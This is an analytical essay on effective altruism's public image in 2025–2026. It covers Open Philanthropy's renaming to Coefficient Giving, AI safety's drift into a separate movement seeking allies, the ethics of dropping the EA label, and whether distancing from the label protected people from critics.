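On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (Coefficient Giving, 2025) gives several reasons. The organisation had started as, in effect, the outsourced staff of Good Ventures, and outsiders still thought the two were the same, although it now advised many other donors. People also confused it with better-known organisations. "Open" had referred partly to unusual transparency. In the early years staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote publicly about the possible drawbacks of people they had just hired, but they gave up these practices as the organisation grew.

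The leaders discussed changing the name in February 2025 and agreed to keep it unless they found one they loved. A naming agency then suggested "Coefficient", the term for a number that multiplies whatever is next to it. "Co" was meant to suggest collaboration, and "efficient" an interest in cost-effectiveness.

Neither this account of the name change nor the chief executive's essay on the organisation's plans, published the same day (Coefficient Giving, 2025), mentions effective altruism. The omission is striking because the organisation had paid for much of the movement. But the evidence for its stated reasons is good. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that outside donors had given more than $300 million on its advice over about two years, mostly to global health. The old name had never referred to effective altruism, so replacing it did not remove any mention of the movement. The organisation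 also still chooses causes with the movement's standard checklist.

Open Philanthropy's change of name to Coefficient Giving may make the funder harder to follow. A reader who remembers the 2023 stories about Open Philanthropy's fellows in Congress may not recognise the new name in a story today. Each of its funds also now shows its own selection of featured grants, whereas all the programmes used to share one central database. Outside analysts had relied on that database, although it was incomplete.

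### A separate field looks for allies

In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026), a former diplomat who joined effective altruism, argues that AI safety is becoming a separate movement. She writes that it now has its own training programmes, and that many people enter them because they worry about AI and have no interest in effective altruism. Most of those she knows work on subjects such as computer chips, cybersecurity and the enforcement of export controls. Many would rather not have the label "AI safety" either.

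The word "security" is useful in Washington, where officials may be more willing to listen to an expert on chip smuggling to China than to a philosopher. Some university groups have renamed their programmes "AI security" for similar reasons. Effective altruism had few allies in Washington. In a Politico quote cited by Transformer, a former Biden official said that people in Silicon Valley placed effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", the left-wing senator, while the left in Washington thought they were "the devil".

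Campaigners have looked for partners with no connection to the movement, such as the actors' union that backed SB 1047 and the conservative broadcasters who endorsed the declaration on AI policy. Alex McCoy, who builds Humans First's coalition on the left, wants campaigns to start with the people AI already affects most, because he expects them to fight hardest. Transformer's examples include graduates who can't find work, women humiliated by sexual deepfakes, and moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Few of them belong to the AI safety field.

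John Sherman, who worked in television before becoming a campaigner, describes an Ohio family in which the father worries about new AI rules at his office and a data centre being built behind the school, and the daughter wants to leave college for a construction job. Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he thinks campaigners will reach such a family only by "side roads".

Allies can leave once they get what they want. If the company moves the data centre twenty miles away, the father gets what he wanted, but the models are no safer. A coalition that wants independent inspection of powerful AI systems is more likely to hold together, because a union worried about surveillance at work and a researcher worried about loss of control could both use the results.

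### Is it honest to drop the name?

People have argued for dropping the effective altruism label partly because it tells listeners so little. Most of the Americans who now fear AI have never been involved in effective altruism. A researcher who shows that a model can help an amateur make a virus should not have to answer for Sam Bankman-Fried first. Effective altruists have a further reason to drop the label, since they are supposed to judge a name by its results. Even the essayist who accused 80,000 Hours of treating the search for the best cause as finished accepts that not everyone needs to put the movement's name on their work.

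The essayist complained that people had gone from not mentioning effective altruism to disparaging it. Anyone who looks up the history of AI safety will find the movement there, the essayist argued, so a researcher who calls it foolish also casts doubt on the ideas that came from it. Others on the forum argued that ties a reporter can find in ten minutes do little damage if people admit to them, but that evasive answers make them look like a secret. Several members said Anthropic's answers had made them less willing to believe the company on more important subjects.

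Dropping the label also hurts the people who keep it. Suppose the public can name ten effective altruists, one of whom is a convicted fraudster. If six of the other nine stop using the label, the fraudster goes from one in ten to one in four. Each of the six protects their own reputation but worsens the movement's. Some members compared this to a tragedy of the commons, in which people use up a shared resource because nobody has enough reason to look after it.

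Another worry is that people who tone down their aims to win influence may lose sight of them. One member wrote an essay describing three ways this could happen. An organisation might keep gathering influence and never decide it was time to use it. It might hire people who care less about extinction, and its aims would shift a little each year as the most committed staff left. Or its staff might start to want the approval of their new circle, where nobody admires them for worrying about extinction. As a possible example, the essayist cited a summary of AI's risks used in BlueDot Impact's course, which covered discrimination, copyright and privacy before catastrophe. The essayist had met graduates of the course who seemed not to know that anyone feared extinction.

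AI ethics scholars would probably find that summary an improvement. But the essayist did not count those harms as the "real risks", and thought that making AI less racist hardly mattered compared with the long-run future. An ally who had joined a coalition to fight discrimination would want to know that some of its leaders thought this way. Leaving out effective altruism comes closest to deception here, because the missing fact would change the ally's decision.

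The same test applies to most of the other cases. It is reasonable for an engineer who secures data centres never to mention the movement. A policy adviser paid by one of the movement's donors should tell the senator they advise, who may want a second opinion. The president of an AI company can decline the label, but shouldn't pretend to know little about the movement when a journalist asks.

### The movement speaks for itself

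The Centre for Effective Altruism has chosen to seek publicity. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP in an interview carried by eNCA that the attention since the summer of 2026 was a chance to open up. He said the movement could do "a better job explaining" its ideas, which he called "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret in good faith. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, was glad that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, but admitted that this sometimes left its story untold.

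Robinson also objected to equating effective altruism with AI safety. He said that AI currently gets the most emphasis, but that global health has for many years received "much more money than AI". That is a fair description of the past, and even in 2025 AI safety received only about a third of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed.

The claim may already be out of date for new grants. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's chief executive warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, but by September the organisation expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety. GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million in 2026 for the global health work GiveWell recommends, less than a fifth of that amount. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because Coefficient Giving has other health programmes, GiveWell has many other donors, and some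 of the AI grants will take years to spend. Even so, global health would need unusually high funding for the year to stay ahead of AI safety.

Olvera wants more members to talk about the movement's other work. She cites Sri Lanka's bans on the most dangerous pesticides, which cut suicides by about 70%, as an example of the kind of policy the movement's donors have supported elsewhere. She also rejects the "doomer" image. She says that the people who put the chance of human extinction above 50% are a loud minority within AI safety, and that MacAskill found the arguments of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* disappointing. She suspects that some of this minority privately believe the risk is smaller and express certainty to make people act.

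Olvera bases that suspicion on conversations and names nobody, so it is weak evidence that anyone is exaggerating. Her broader point is consistent with the surveys, in which the typical AI researcher gives a much lower figure. But it won't satisfy the administration, because someone who sees a 10% chance of AI killing everybody is no doomer by Olvera's standard, yet would still want strict rules.

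Other members defend the work on AI directly. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist, told AFP at the New York conference in October that he had once found the subject "a little bit off-putting" and had been "totally wrong about it".

### Did distancing work?

Efforts to keep a distance from effective altruism didn't stop critics from using the label. After the Wall Street Journal profiled Askell in February 2026, Orlowski (2026), in *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, wrote that the reaction had exposed an effective altruist influence that was "previously kept well hidden". Newspapers had written about Anthropic's links to the movement for years, but the company's reluctance to discuss them made it easier for Orlowski to present them as a discovery.

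Jacob Coxon's resignation drew a similar response that September. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel first took it at face value. After his son looked into Coxon's past, Goertzel described him in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026) as a "long-time AGI doomer" whose network had helped to plan the publicity. He still considered Coxon technically strong and said his fear seemed heartfelt. If the fear was sincere, a history in the movement would mean that Coxon had held his views for longer than readers supposed, which is no reason to think them false.

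Dario Amodei appeared in the memo despite his denials, but it didn't shut him out of the White House. Days after the memo became public, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's man of the moment* that Amodei had gone from being the target of a smear campaign to having a private dinner there with Trump, although officials had earlier advised against a meeting. Running one of the most important AI companies in the world surely did more to get him invited than anything he had said about effective altruism.

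Famous people are a poor test of whether distancing works, however, because reporters had good reason to look up their pasts. Distancing probably works better for a junior researcher or a small policy group that no newspaper will investigate. Nobody knows how often it succeeds, because a Republican office that hires an expert on chip smuggling without asking about effective altruism doesn't make the news.

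The new vocabulary has not won over the movement's critics on the left either. After the Democrats' gains in the November 2026 midterm elections, *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) announced plans for an institute to oppose the whole bundle of ideologies. Torres hoped to find an audience among the young progressives entering Congress.
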